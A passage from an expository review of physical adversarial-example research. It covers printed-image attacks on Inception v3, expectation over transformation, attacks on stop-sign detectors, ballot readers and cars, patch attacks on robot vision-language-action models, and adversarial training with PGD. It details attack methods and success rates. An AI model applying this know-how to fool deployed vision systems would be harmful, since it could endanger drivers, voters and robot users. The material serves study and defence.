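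Average-case destruction rates are based on even fewer images, because only those that fooled the network count. The 12.5% rate for FGSM at ε = 16 would fit 6 images out of 48. The gaps between the three attacks at ε = 16 are still each more than three times their standard error, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. But the difference at ε = 4 between FGSM (46.7%) and the basic iterative method (52.4%) means very little by itself.

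### Survival and success are different things

An attacker presumably cares about how many photos the network gets wrong, which depends on how many images fooled it before printing and how many of those still fool it when photographed. By this measure, the basic iterative method did better than FGSM in the average case at ε = 4. The network classified 48.0% of the iterated photos correctly, compared with 52.9% of the FGSM photos.

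Printing undid a larger share of the iterated attack's successes, but that attack had fooled the network on more images before printing. On the image files, it reduced accuracy to 12.7%, compared with 33.3% for FGSM. If the network correctly classified the clean version of every image it got right under attack, the iterated attack fooled it on about 62 images in 100 and FGSM on about 44. Multiplying these figures by the survival rates gives about 29 images that still fooled the network after printing for the iterated attack and about 24 for FGSM.

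Even this small advantage may not be real, because the randomly chosen images for the iterated attack happened to be harder to classify. Accuracy on clean photos was 63.7% for those images and 72.5% for the FGSM images. From those baselines, FGSM lowered accuracy by 20 percentage points and the iterated method by 16. Given the sample sizes, the average case shows no clear difference between the two attacks at ε = 4.

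The results therefore clearly support the claim that FGSM is the better attack for printed images at ε = 16. At smaller values of ε, the evidence for the claim is the destruction rates and the prefiltered case, where FGSM leads by a wide margin at every ε.

### Why printing undoes the iterated attacks

Kurakin and colleagues propose that iterative methods find subtler perturbations, which printing and photographing are more likely to destroy. As in their account of transfer, the iterated image is fitted too closely, in this case to exact pixel values. Every value is slightly different in the photo, so the perturbation may no longer work.

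A simpler possible explanation is that the iterated perturbations are smaller, since they change many pixel values by less than the limit, and printing should remove less of a larger change. Comparing FGSM at ε = 4 with the basic iterative method at ε = 16 might separate the two explanations. In the prefiltered case, printing destroyed 32.4% of the smaller FGSM perturbations and 60.0% of the iterated ones, so size alone does not seem to explain the difference. In the average case, however, the rates were 46.7% and 40.4%, which does not support that conclusion.

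#### The surprise in the prefiltered case

Prefiltering, which removes the images on which the attack has already failed, raised the share of misclassified photos from 64% to 95% for FGSM at ε = 16. It lowered the share for the iterated attacks, from 51% to 40% with the basic iterative method and from 40% to 12.5% with the least-likely class method. Removing failures should help an attacker, and Kurakin and colleagues had not expected the decrease. They suggest that iterative methods often achieve very high confidence through fine adjustments between pixels, which are lost when the image is photographed. If so, selecting the most confident digital successes would favor the images most likely to fail as photos.

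Part of the fall in error occurs because prefiltering removes images that the network gets wrong even without an attack, which count towards the average-case error. For the least-likely class method, this lowered the error on clean photos from 29% to 4%. The gap in error between clean and adversarial photos narrowed only slightly, from 11 percentage points to 8, and for the basic iterative method it widened from 24 points to 33. The lower error rates alone therefore do not show that prefiltering made the iterated attacks weaker.

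The destruction rates are better evidence for the paper's explanation because they exclude images that the network misclassified when clean. With prefiltering, they rose from 40.4% to 60.0% for the basic iterative method and from 72.2% to 87.5% for the least-likely class method. But prefiltering may also have selected images whose true class is easy to recognise, especially if the confidence threshold applied to the clean files as well as the adversarial ones. The network would classify such images correctly again as soon as the perturbation weakened. Sorting the images separately by the network's confidence in the clean file and in the adversarial file would help distinguish these explanations.

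The filter also selected different images for each attack. Almost every adversarial image from the least-likely class method caused a top-5 error, so nearly any image that the network classified correctly and confidently could qualify. FGSM left the true class in the top five for 59% of random images, so its filter kept only the minority that were unusually easy to fool. This difference also appears in the accuracy on clean photos, which was 81.8% in the FGSM set and 95.8% in the least-likely class set. The gap between destruction rates of 5.1% and 87.5% therefore reflects the choice of images as well as the attacks.

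### Brightness, blur, noise and JPEG compression

Printing and photographing change an image in many ways at once. To see which changes matter, the researchers applied simpler transformations directly to the image files. They used the same 1,000 images, drawn at random from the ImageNet validation set, for every attack and transformation. This avoids the differences between image sets that complicate the photo experiment, although each destruction rate still counts only the images that the attack had caused the classifier to mislabel.

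With ε = 16, the top-1 destruction rates were:

| Transformation | FGSM and basic iterative method | Iterative least-likely class |
|---|---|---|
| Changed brightness or contrast | below 5% | below 20% |
| Gaussian blur, Gaussian noise or JPEG compression | higher, up to 80–90% for the basic iterative method | up to 80–90% |

FGSM images again stayed misclassified most often overall, and least-likely class images least often. This result, from a larger, shared set of images, is probably the best support for the ranking in the photo experiment. No transformation restored the right label to every adversarial image.

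Brightness and contrast probably matter so little because changing them preserves the pattern of positive and negative differences between the adversarial image and the clean one. Making a picture brighter adds the same amount to every pixel value, so the differences stay unchanged except where values reach 0 or 255. Raising the contrast multiplies the differences by the same factor as the rest of the picture.

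Blurring replaces each value with a weighted average of its neighbourhood. If four neighbouring values have changed by +16, −16, +16 and −16, a plain average cancels the perturbation, but if all four have changed by +16, the average change is still +16. So blur removes patterns that alternate from pixel to pixel and leaves broad ones largely intact. JPEG compression has a similar effect, because it stores fine detail less precisely than coarse detail. Phones normally save photos as JPEG files, so compression may well have affected the perturbations in the photo experiment too.

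Noise adds a random amount to each pixel value but leaves the adversarial pattern in place. If noise still restores the correct label, the pattern must have worked only in combination with nearly exact values of the other pixels. That fits the idea that the perturbation depends on fine adjustments between pixels better than the idea that the camera blurs it away.

Top-5 destruction rates were usually higher than top-1 rates, both here and in the photo experiment. For FGSM at ε = 16 in the prefiltered case, printing destroyed 39.4% of the top-5 errors but only 5.1% of the top-1 errors. The classifier still misclassified most of the printed FGSM images, but for many of them it ranked the true class in its top five.

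### The phone app

By November 2016, the researchers had added a demonstration with a phone app. They printed a photograph of a washing machine and adversarial versions of it with ε = 4 and ε = 8, then viewed the prints through TensorFlow Camera Demo, an open-source app that labels images from the phone's camera. The app recognised the clean print as a washer and mislabelled both adversarial prints. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017), a blog post that Ian Goodfellow co-wrote, shows a classifier labelling a printed washer as a "safe".

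This was a black-box attack, since the researchers had made the images for Inception v3 and the app used another model. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) points out that the perturbation therefore had to survive a change of network as well as the camera. The two networks were probably related, however, because TensorFlow's documentation for the app describes its classifier as "the Google Inception model".

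The demonstration shows that such an attack can work, but it gives no success rate. Kurakin and colleagues acknowledge that they had not studied the transfer of printed images in detail. They still write that their white-box results "could be extended trivially" to attackers without access to the model, because adversarial images transfer. This seems optimistic for the two iterated attacks. In their digital tests, fewer than half of the successful images from either attack transferred, even between two Inception v3 networks. Printing would presumably have lowered that share.

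### Angles, distances and objects

Later descriptions sometimes make the experiment sound broader than it was. *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* reports that the photos were taken without careful control but from nearly straight ahead. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) describes the shooting angle and lighting as unconstrained and presents the experiment as a test of changing viewpoints. Wiyatno and colleagues describe it more carefully. They write that the printed images seem to work only in limited settings, where the picture is directly in front of the camera and light, distance and angle vary only slightly. They add that the experiment did not cover larger changes.

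The automatic cropping narrowed the test conditions further. The program used the QR codes to correct the perspective and return each picture to its original size and position, so the network received a well-framed square with nothing around it. A robot's camera would capture the sheet at an unknown size, perhaps tilted and surrounded by other things, without codes to correct for this. The experiment gives no success rates for such views.

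The experiment also used only flat paper, one model of printer and one model of phone. As a camera moves around a solid object, the object's surface appears to change shape and parts of it disappear from view. Shadows can also fall across it. A perturbation on a real object must fool the classifier despite these changes, which the 2016 attacks did not take into account. In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) reported that standard attacks do not consistently fool classifiers when viewpoint and camera noise vary, and they built an attack that includes such changes in its calculation.

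## Later physical experiments with printed images and objects

Kurakin and colleagues spread faint changes over flat pictures and photographed them from almost straight ahead. Later researchers allowed larger changes, moved the camera, or accounted for the printer and camera when computing the attack. A few tested commercial products.

### Printed eyeglass frames

In *Accessorize to a Crime*, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016) attacked face recognition networks whose weights they knew. They printed coloured patterns, attached them to eyeglass frames and wore the frames in front of a camera. According to the survey *Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition* (2020), the frames cover about 6.5% of a 224 by 224 face image, or some 3,300 pixels. Those pixels could take almost any colour while the rest of the face stayed unchanged, whereas at ε = 16 every pixel may change slightly.

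To make the pattern work on camera, Sharif and colleagues also minimised the loss summed over several photos of the wearer, so that the frames would still work after small head movements, and favoured smooth patterns over speckled ones. According to Wiyatno and colleagues, Sharif's team found out which colours the printer could produce by photographing a printed palette covering a fifth of the RGB colour space and treating the colours in the photo as the printable ones.

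Three of the researchers wore the frames, and each avoided recognition at least 80% of the time. When the goal was to make the network classify the wearer as a particular other person, the success rates were 88%, 87.87% and 16.13%. In 2016, prints made with the iterative least-likely class method had almost never produced the chosen label, so the two high rates are a clear advance. But three wearers are too few to tell how often the frames would work for other people.

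### Stop signs at two distances

In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) asked whether printed attacks would still work on a camera in a moving car. They used FGSM, the basic iterative method and L-BFGS to attack YOLO, a detector that finds and labels objects in a larger scene. For FGSM they set ε to 51, about three times the largest value in the 2016 photo experiment, to make the attack more likely to succeed. The basic iterative method took 20 steps of 10 units each.

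They printed 100 stop signs on A4 paper, each in a clean version and three adversarial ones, and photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. They did the same with 30 signs attacked through a separate traffic-sign classifier. YOLO then detected a stop sign in these shares of the photos:

| Network attacked | Distance | Clean | FGSM | Iterated | L-BFGS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO | 0.5 m | 65% | 57% | 29% | 34% |
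| YOLO | 1.5 m | 28% | 29% | 27% | 33% |
| Classifier | 0.5 m | 67% | 47% | 40% | 67% |
| Classifier | 1.5 m | 30% | 7% | 20% | 34% |

The iterated attack more than halved YOLO's detection rate at 0.5 metres and had no visible effect at 1.5 metres. Lu and colleagues explain that a camera has a fixed resolution, so a fine pattern blurs away as the sign gets smaller in the picture. However, YOLO missed 72% of the clean signs at 1.5 metres, so there were few detections for any attack to prevent.

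The FGSM signs made for the classifier worked better against the detector from farther away, probably because their patterns were coarser. Their perturbations also had to transfer from the classifier to YOLO, which Lu and colleagues used to evaluate all the photos.

The paper repeats the 2016 definition of the destruction rate, but its figures match fractions of the 65 and 28 signs that YOLO found in the clean photos. If they are read that way, the iterated attack hid 68% of the detectable signs at 0.5 metres and 14% at 1.5 metres, while FGSM hid 22% and 18%. At close range, then, the iterated attack survived printing better than FGSM, the reverse of the 2016 ranking. The larger perturbations and the switch from a classifier to a detector may both have contributed to this reversal.

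In a road test, the researchers attached larger prints to a real stop sign and drove towards it several times with a camera on the windshield, running YOLO on two frames per second. They report, without giving rates, that the detector rarely mislabelled the adversarial signs. In one run it labelled a sign a sports ball in two frames and recognised it in all the others. In a small laboratory test of viewing angle, the only consistent error was the label "toilet", which appeared from a single angle at about 20 centimetres.

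Lu and colleagues concluded that a car could overcome occasional errors by combining its predictions from many frames. They acknowledged that their attack on YOLO was not ideal, because it tried to change all of the detector's outputs instead of only its confidence in the stop sign. None of their attacks accounted for the camera's movement, so the results show that standard attacks fail under these conditions, but do not rule out that a better attack could succeed. They asked whether such an attack was possible, and suggested that adversarial examples might prove a mere curiosity if it was not.

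### Averaging the loss over many views

Athalye and colleagues answered with a method called expectation over transformation, first released the same month. It looks for one image that works on average over a chosen range of views. Let v be a random transformation, such as a rotation followed by a change in brightness, and let v(X′) be the picture that reaches the network. For a target class y′, the attack solves

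minimise E_v[ J(v(X′), y′) + λ‖LAB(v(X′)) − LAB(v(X))‖₂ ].

The first term is the loss for the target class. The second, weighted by λ, is the distance between the altered and original images in LAB, a colour space in which distances roughly match perceived differences. This penalty replaces the ε-box.

Nobody can compute the average over all views exactly, so the attack draws a new sample of views at every step. The same idea fits into the targeted form of the basic iterative method:

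Xₜ₊₁ = Clip{Xₜ − α sign( (1/n) Σₖ ∇ₓJ(vₖ(Xₜ), y′) )}.

Back-propagation runs through the network and then through each transformation vₖ, which tells the attacker how a pixel of the printed image affects the loss in that view. (Athalye and colleagues used projected gradient descent on their own objective, with clipping only to the range of valid pixel values.)

An example with two neighbouring pixels shows why averaging matters. Suppose an attacker wants to raise the loss, and the gradient in the first view is (3, −1). In the second view, the camera has shifted so that the two pixels trade places, and the gradient for the printed image is (−1, 3). An attack based only on the first view raises the first pixel by α and lowers the second by α. If the loss is linear over this distance, it rises by 4α in the first view and falls by 4α in the second. The average gradient is (1, 1), so the averaged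 attack raises both pixels by α. The loss then rises by 2α in each view, which is half the first attack's gain in the first view. Athalye and colleagues likewise found that a wider range of views generally requires a larger perturbation.

For solid objects, the attacker changes the texture (the colour pattern on the surface), and the transformation includes rendering the object from a random angle. For a fixed pose, each rendered pixel is a weighted sum of texture pixels plus a constant, so its gradient is easy to compute. Athalye and colleagues averaged over 40 views at each step, so a step requires about 40 times as many gradients as a step of the basic iterative method. They reused up to 80% of the views in the next step because new poses took a lot of computation.

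They tested the attack on Inception v3 with randomly chosen target classes:

| Test | Number of objects or images | Views of each | Classified as the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat images, simulated views | 1,000 | 1,000 | 96.4% |
| Solid objects, simulated views | 200 | 100 | 83.4% |
| 3D-printed turtle, target "rifle" | 1 | 100 photos | 82% |
| 3D-printed baseball, target "espresso" | 1 | 100 photos | 59% |

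The network recognised the adversarial turtle correctly in 2% of the photos and the baseball in 10%. It labelled unaltered prints of both objects correctly every time. Many of the remaining wrong labels were close to the target, such as "revolver" for the turtle and "coffee" for the baseball.

These results refute the idea that a change of viewpoint always defeats an attack, although they come from only two printed objects. They are a less complete answer to the objection about distance, because the simulated camera distances for the printed objects ranged from 2.5 to 3.0 units, a factor of 1.2, whereas Lu and colleagues had tripled the distance. The target was also a classifier rather than a detector.

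That December, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017), who had all worked on the stop-sign study, reported in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* that they had made physical objects that fooled detectors after all. They needed large perturbations for the attack to work across sequences of images.

### A small repetition of the 2016 experiment

Large changes make physical attacks easier to carry out but also easier to notice. Xu, Szyller and colleagues (2024), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, returned to small max-norm budgets and the 2016 design. They printed six ImageNet photographs on an office laser printer, photographed the sheets with a handheld iPhone, cropped the pictures automatically and classified them with ResNet-50. They compared FGSM with projected gradient descent, which started at a random point and took 12 steps of one unit.

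They also ran a version of each attack that uses real photos. At each step, the researchers print the current image, photograph it and feed the photo to the network. They compute the gradient at the photo but apply it to the image file:

Xₜ₊₁ = Clip{Xₜ + α sign(∇J(photo(Xₜ), y))}.

The forward pass thus uses the real effects of the printer and camera, while the backward pass treats them as the identity function, as if the photo were an exact copy of the file. This approximation is called a straight-through estimator. Xu and colleagues argue that it suits sign steps especially well because brightening a pixel in the file also brightens it in the photo, so the approximation may get the size of the gradient wrong but always gets the sign right. This claim is too strong, because a blurry photo mixes neighbouring pixels, so the true gradient for one pixel also depends on its neighbours and can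 have the opposite sign. Xu and colleagues themselves note that imperfect cropping breaks the assumption.

The experiment used 113 printouts. The table shows how many of six images the network still classified correctly. The network classified five of the six clean images correctly, both as files and as photos.

| Attack | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, files | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
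| FGSM, photos | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| FGSM using real photos, photos | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Projected gradient descent, files | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Projected gradient descent, photos | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Projected gradient descent using real photos, photos | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At ε = 4, ordinary projected gradient descent fooled the network on every file, but the network classified three of the six images correctly after printing. With the version that used real photos, it classified none of the printed images correctly. So small perturbations can still fool the network after printing if the attacker optimises them for the printer and camera. But with only six images, a result of zero is still compatible with a true accuracy of almost 40%.

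FGSM's 2016 advantage on printed images did not clearly reappear. The classifier labeled as many photos correctly under ordinary FGSM as under ordinary projected gradient descent at three of the four budgets, and one more at ε = 2. Six images are too few to settle the matter, because in 2016 accuracy under the two attacks differed by 13 percentage points on photos of randomly chosen images at ε = 16, which is less than one image in six.

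The loss curves help explain why extra steps may be wasted on printed images. Ordinary projected gradient descent reduced accuracy on the digital files to zero within two steps. The loss on the files kept rising after that, but the increase did not carry over to the photos. This fits Kurakin and colleagues' explanation that iterated attacks rely on details that printing destroys.

### Printed ballots

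Two studies of ballot-reading networks tested many more prints. Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (*Busting the Paper Ballot*, 2025) considered an attacker who controls a ballot printer and wants blank voting bubbles to count as marked. They trained their own six classifiers because they had no access to the software in real voting machines. They used auto-PGD, a version of projected gradient descent that adjusts its own step size. They maximised a loss based on the difference between logits, because the cross-entropy gradient often rounded to zero.

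They printed 500 adversarial blank bubbles for each classifier and budget on an office laser printer, then scanned them. Accuracy was as follows:

| Classifier | Clean, printed | ε = 16, files | ε = 16, printed | ε = 64, printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 84.8% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| CaiT (transformer) | 100% | 0% | 13.6% | 0% |
| Twins (transformer) | 100% | 0% | 84.4% | 83.6% |
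| ResNet-20 | 99.4% | 0% | 96.2% | 80.4% |
| VGG-16 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 81.2% |
| Small convolutional network | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

The attack fooled all six classifiers on every image file at ε = 16, but once the images were printed, it remained highly effective against only two. A black-and-white laser printer imitates grey with patterns of black dots, which probably ruins many faint differences. The researchers also passed every scan through a network trained to remove printing noise, because accuracy on clean prints was otherwise below 90%. The attack did not account for this network, so the table does not show how much of the protection came from printing alone.

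Kamal, Eada and colleagues (2026) followed up in *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* with 144,000 printed bubbles, four classifiers and six kinds of attack. Max-norm auto-PGD at ε = 16 again reduced VGG-16 and ResNet-20 to zero accuracy on the digital files, but both classified every print correctly. CaiT's accuracy on the prints was 54%. Half of the bubbles were filled in and the attack usually flipped only the blank ones, so this is close to complete success for an attacker who wants to add votes. If CaiT read all the filled bubbles correctly, it classified only 8% of the blank ones correctly.

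Kamal and colleagues also tested an attack that limits the sum of all the pixel changes rather than the largest one, so it can make larger changes to fewer pixels. It was weaker than the max-norm attack on the digital files but stronger on prints. At a limit that election experts had judged unnoticeable, it lowered VGG-16's accuracy on prints to 70.8%, while ResNet-20 still got 97.1% of those prints right.

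Mahmood and colleagues argue that even a 5% success rate might be enough to flip some elections. Blank bubbles are supposed to look identical, so an attacker could also print one successful pattern on many ballots.

### Robots and vision-language models

Recent physical attacks on larger models mostly use conspicuous patches. Several target vision-language-action models, which control a robot from camera images and a written instruction. In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026), researchers placed a printed square, 18 centimetres wide, in front of a robot arm controlled by OpenVLA-7B. The patch faced the camera almost directly. In 50 trials per condition, the robot's success rate fell from 72% to 12% on one task and from 58% to 8% on another.

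Making a robot do something specific is harder. *Enhancing Visual Task-Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models via Closed-Loop Optimization* (2026) describes a patch meant to make a robot pick up a watch when it had been told to pick up a toy bee. The patch worked in 8 of 15 trials and an earlier attack worked in 4 of 15, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers included changes of perspective and printer colour in the optimisation, much as Athalye and colleagues had.

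*Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks* (2026) reports that light projected onto a scene caused errors in models that describe or answer questions about images. One model described a bowl on a shelf as a coffee table with a built-in sink. This shows that such models can also fail on real scenes, but it is not a test of small printed perturbations.

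### Traffic signs and cars on the market

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) ran the best test of whether laboratory success carries over to products, reported in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*. They recreated three published attacks that use printed stickers to hide traffic signs from detectors, and tried them on four car models from 2023 and 2024. They had no access to the cars' software, so they made the stickers using two public detectors and relied on the attacks transferring to the cars. There were five pairings of car and sign type, two with stop signs and three with 25 mph signs. Combined with the three attacks and two public detectors, these gave 30 combinations.

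Twenty-eight of these 30 failed in all three runs. The other two, both against the same car's stop-sign recognition, succeeded in all three. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average transfer success rate of 51.6% in the original papers. Wang and colleagues drove at 5 mph on a rooftop parking lot in sunny weather, so high speed and darkness cannot explain the failures.

The researchers suggest that memory in the cars' software may be a major reason. Three of the four cars kept a detected sign in memory for at least a minute after the researchers had hidden it, until the car passed the place where it had stood. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work at every moment when the car could detect the sign. An attack with a 90% chance of success at each of ten independent moments hides the sign throughout the approach only about 35% of the time. The same memory helps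 attacks that make a car detect a nonexistent sign, because one false detection is enough.

The attacks probably failed at least partly because they transferred poorly from the public detectors to the cars' own software. Memory cannot explain all of the failures, because all six attacks on stop-sign recognition failed against the one car that did not remember signs. Both successful attacks were against a car that did remember them.

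## Training experiments: which attack yields a robust network

Researchers use attacks in adversarial training to make networks more robust. Under the min-max formulation, training on a better attack should yield a more robust network. In November 2016, Kurakin and colleagues reported no benefit from training on iterated attacks. Seven months later, Mądry and colleagues trained on projected gradient descent (PGD) and obtained networks that withstood it much of the time. PGD probably became the usual name for the attack more because of this success than because of the theory.

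### One-step training on ImageNet

In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin and colleagues trained Inception v3 in batches of 32 images. They replaced 16 images in each batch with adversarial versions and minimised

(Σ J over clean images + 0.3 Σ J over adversarial images) / (16 + 0.3 × 16).

Adversarial images thus made up half of each batch but only 23% (4.8/20.8) of the weight in the loss. Networks trained with a single fixed ε had become robust only to that value, so the researchers drew a new ε between 0 and 16 for each image. Small values were more likely, and the average was about 5.8.

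They chose the one-step least-likely class method as the training attack because it gave good accuracy on both clean and adversarial images. The top-1 accuracies at ε = 16 were:

| Test images | Ordinary training | One-step adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 78.4% | 77.6% |
| One-step least-likely class | 29.5% | 73.9% |
| Basic iterative method | 25.9% | 23.2% |
| Iterative least-likely class | 0.7% | 1.5% |

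Training removed nearly all of the damage from the one-step attack and lowered clean accuracy by less than a percentage point. But the trained network did slightly worse than the ordinary one against the basic iterative method at every ε tested. A second network with the same kind of training scored 21.0% against this method at ε = 16, so the lack of improvement was not limited to one run.

The obvious remedy was to train on images made by iterative attacks. Kurakin and colleagues found that this took a lot of computation, lowered clean accuracy significantly and gave no robustness, but they published no figures or settings for these attempts. They suggested that much larger networks might be necessary, and had some related evidence. When they varied the number of filters in Inception v3 from half to twice the usual number, wider networks gained more from training on one-step attacks. At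 double width, accuracy on one-step images almost equalled accuracy on clean ones, but no network came close to that on images made by iterative attacks.

### Label leaking

When Kurakin and colleagues used FGSM for both training and testing, the attack made the images easier to classify. The network classified 87.0% of the adversarial images correctly at ε = 16, compared with 76.6% of the clean ones.

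FGSM uses the true label to decide which way to move each pixel, so the perturbation carries information about that label. In logistic regression, the simplest case, the perturbation is −εy sign(w), which is one fixed pattern for one class and its negative for the other. A linear classifier cannot exploit this, but a deep network could learn to infer the class from the pattern.

Kurakin and colleagues call this label leaking. They say a label has leaked if the network correctly classifies the adversarial image made with the true label but misclassifies the one made without it. When they trained and tested with the one-step least-likely class method, which does not use the true label, accuracy on adversarial images (72.0%) did not exceed accuracy on clean ones (77.3%). Label leaking also disappeared with iterated attacks, presumably because their perturbations are more varied and harder to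 predict.

The MNIST network that Goodfellow and colleagues had trained on FGSM images in 2014 also leaked labels, but on at most 79 of 10,000 images, too few for anyone to have noticed. For tests, Kurakin and colleagues recommend replacing the true label in FGSM with the network's own prediction. Training on that version barely helped, raising accuracy under ordinary FGSM at ε = 16 from 36.7% to 40.0%.

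### Gradient masking

Label leaking cannot explain the 73.9% in the table above, because the attack used there does not use the true label. Tramèr and colleagues found another reason to distrust the figure. One-step training minimises the loss on images that depend on the network's own gradient, and this loss can become small in two ways. The network may be robust, so that the loss is low throughout the ε-box. Or the gradient at the clean image may point in a direction that does little to raise the loss, so that the one-step image has a low loss while other images in the box still have a high one. They call this second case a degenerate minimum. The network then has masked gradients, meaning that attacks that follow its gradients can miss adversarial images nearby.

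Even with a one-pixel image, a random first step can help an attack find a higher loss. Let d be the change in the pixel's value, and let ε = 8, so that d can range from −8 to 8. Suppose the loss is 0 at d = 0 and has slope −1 between d = −0.5 and d = 0.5 and slope 1 everywhere else. The highest loss is then 7, at d = 8. The gradient at the clean image is negative, so FGSM moves to d = −8, where the loss is −7. The basic iterative method with α = 1 alternates between d = −1 and d = 0, and the loss is 0 at both points. With two steps of size 4, it moves to −4 and back to 0. But if the attacker first moves the pixel by 4 in a random direction and then takes one gradient step of 4, the attack reaches d = 8 half of the time and returns to d = 0 otherwise, for an average loss of 3.5.

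Tramèr and colleagues proposed this random step as an attack. They spent half of the budget on random signs and the other half on a single gradient step towards the least likely class. They tried it on an ordinary Inception v3 and on the network that Kurakin and colleagues had trained. The top-1 error rates on 10,000 images, with ε at 16/256 of the pixel range, were:

| Attack | Ordinary network | One-step-trained network |
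|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| Random step, then one gradient step | 80.0% | 64.8% |
| Two gradient steps | 86.3% | 58.3% |

The trained network misclassified 22.0% of clean images. A single gradient step raised that error rate by less than five points, while a random step followed by a gradient step raised it by 43. Two gradient steps were a stronger attack than a random step and a gradient step on the ordinary network, but a weaker one on the trained network, so the trained network's gradient at the clean image was a worse direction for the first step than a random one.

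The other measurements are consistent with this. After one-step training, the one-step attack reached only 7% of the iterated attack's loss, compared with 19% on the ordinary network. The cosine similarity between the two attacks' perturbations fell from 0.13 to 0.02. The gradients' average length was greater than in the ordinary network, so they had not vanished.

Transferred images also revealed the problem. One-step images made on an ordinary Inception v4 caused a 36.3% error rate on the trained network, more than images made from its own gradients. An attacker who knows the weights should do better than one who does not, so this reversal is a sign of gradient masking. Images made on the trained network were also weaker against other networks, causing 31.1% error on Inception v4, compared with 39.2% for images made on the ordinary Inception v3. Training had therefore weakened the images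 the attack produced instead of making the network resist strong ones.

To prevent this, Tramèr and colleagues introduced ensemble adversarial training, which generates some of the training images using other networks with fixed weights, so that training cannot affect the gradients behind those images. With Inception-ResNet v2, it reduced the error under the worst transferred attack from 34.5% to 27.0%. It did not make networks robust to white-box iterated attacks. Adding the random step to training did not achieve this either. On MNIST, a network trained on FGSM with a random step correctly classified over 90% of images made with that attack, but only 18.0% of those made with 20 steps of PGD.

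### Training on PGD images

Mądry and colleagues replaced every training image with a PGD image, made from a random starting point. On CIFAR-10, with ε = 8 and a network ten times wider than a standard ResNet, they compared this with other training:

| Training images | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 95.2% | 32.7% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| FGSM | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
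| PGD, 7 steps | 87.3% | 56.1% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

The network trained on FGSM images had both of the earlier problems. It did better on FGSM images than on clean ones, and it misclassified every PGD image. The network trained on PGD images had the lowest accuracy on clean images, but it classified almost half the images correctly under the strongest attack in the table.

The network's accuracy also fell gradually as the attacks became stronger, without the sudden drop that masked gradients produce. Seven-step PGD images made on the network itself reduced its accuracy to 50.0%, while those made on an independently trained copy reduced it to 64.2%. The white-box attack was stronger than the transferred one, as expected when gradients are not masked.

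On MNIST, with ε = 0.3 on a 0 to 1 scale, a network trained with PGD reached 98.8% accuracy on clean digits, 95.6% under FGSM and 89.3% under the strongest attack, which was 100 steps of PGD with 20 starting points. An ordinary network of the same design reached 99.2% on clean digits and 6.4% under FGSM.

The MNIST result may be weak evidence about photographs. Mądry and colleagues found that the trained network's first layer used only three of its 32 filters, each of which cut off pixel values below some threshold. Most MNIST pixels are close to 0 or 1, so a change of 0.3 leaves them on the same side of 0.5, and rounding removes it. Tramèr and colleagues argue that such rounding makes networks about as robust without any adversarial training. But Mądry's team had tried building the features they saw into a network by hand, and PGD fooled that network on every test image. Whether or not thresholding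 alone is enough, CIFAR-10 is better evidence that PGD training works on photographs, because it has no comparable shortcut.

#### Network capacity

A robust network must correctly label every point in the box around each image, not just the image itself, and this may require a more complicated boundary between classes. Mądry and colleagues therefore expected large networks to do better, and tested this on both datasets. Their smallest MNIST network had two convolutional layers, with 2 and 4 filters. It classified digits accurately when trained on clean images, but gave every digit the same label when trained on PGD images. The loss on PGD images fell as they repeatedly doubled the network's size.

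On CIFAR-10, the wider network raised clean accuracy after PGD training from 79.4% to 87.3%, but accuracy under 20-step PGD only from 43.7% to 45.8%. The claim that capacity is crucial therefore rests more on the results from very small MNIST networks than on the CIFAR-10 comparison.

### Why one group failed and the other succeeded

The two groups' training differed in many ways at once:

| | ImageNet, 2016 | CIFAR-10, 2017 |
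|---|---|---|
| Classes | 1,000 | 10 |
| Values per image | 268,203 | 3,072 |
| ε in training | random, up to 16 | 8 |
| Adversarial share of each batch | half | all |
| Start of the iterated attack | original image | random point |

The 2016 column lists the usual settings of Kurakin and colleagues, on the assumption that they kept them when they trained on iterated images. Neither group varied the factors in the table one at a time, but other experiments are relevant to some of them.

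The dataset matters. Na, Ko and Mukhopadhyay (2017), in *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding*, applied the 2016 one-step training to MNIST. With ε = 0.3 on a 0 to 1 scale, their network kept 60.2% accuracy under the basic iterative method and 89.0% under the iterative least-likely class method. The corresponding ImageNet figures were 23.2% and 1.5%. However, the networks also differed, and both attacks start from the original image, where masked gradients weaken attacks most. The MNIST figures may therefore be too high. Tramèr and colleagues' measurement of 18.0% accuracy under PGD suggests the same.

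In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) tested the effect of the number of classes more cleanly. They trained the same network on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, which has images of the same size but ten times as many classes. They used PGD training with ε = 8/255 and tested with AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. Accuracy under attack was 50.5% on CIFAR-10 and 26.9% on CIFAR-100, while clean accuracy fell proportionally less, from 82.4% to 57.6%. More classes make robustness much harder to achieve, though CIFAR-100 also has fewer training images per class. None of these experiments varies image size alone.

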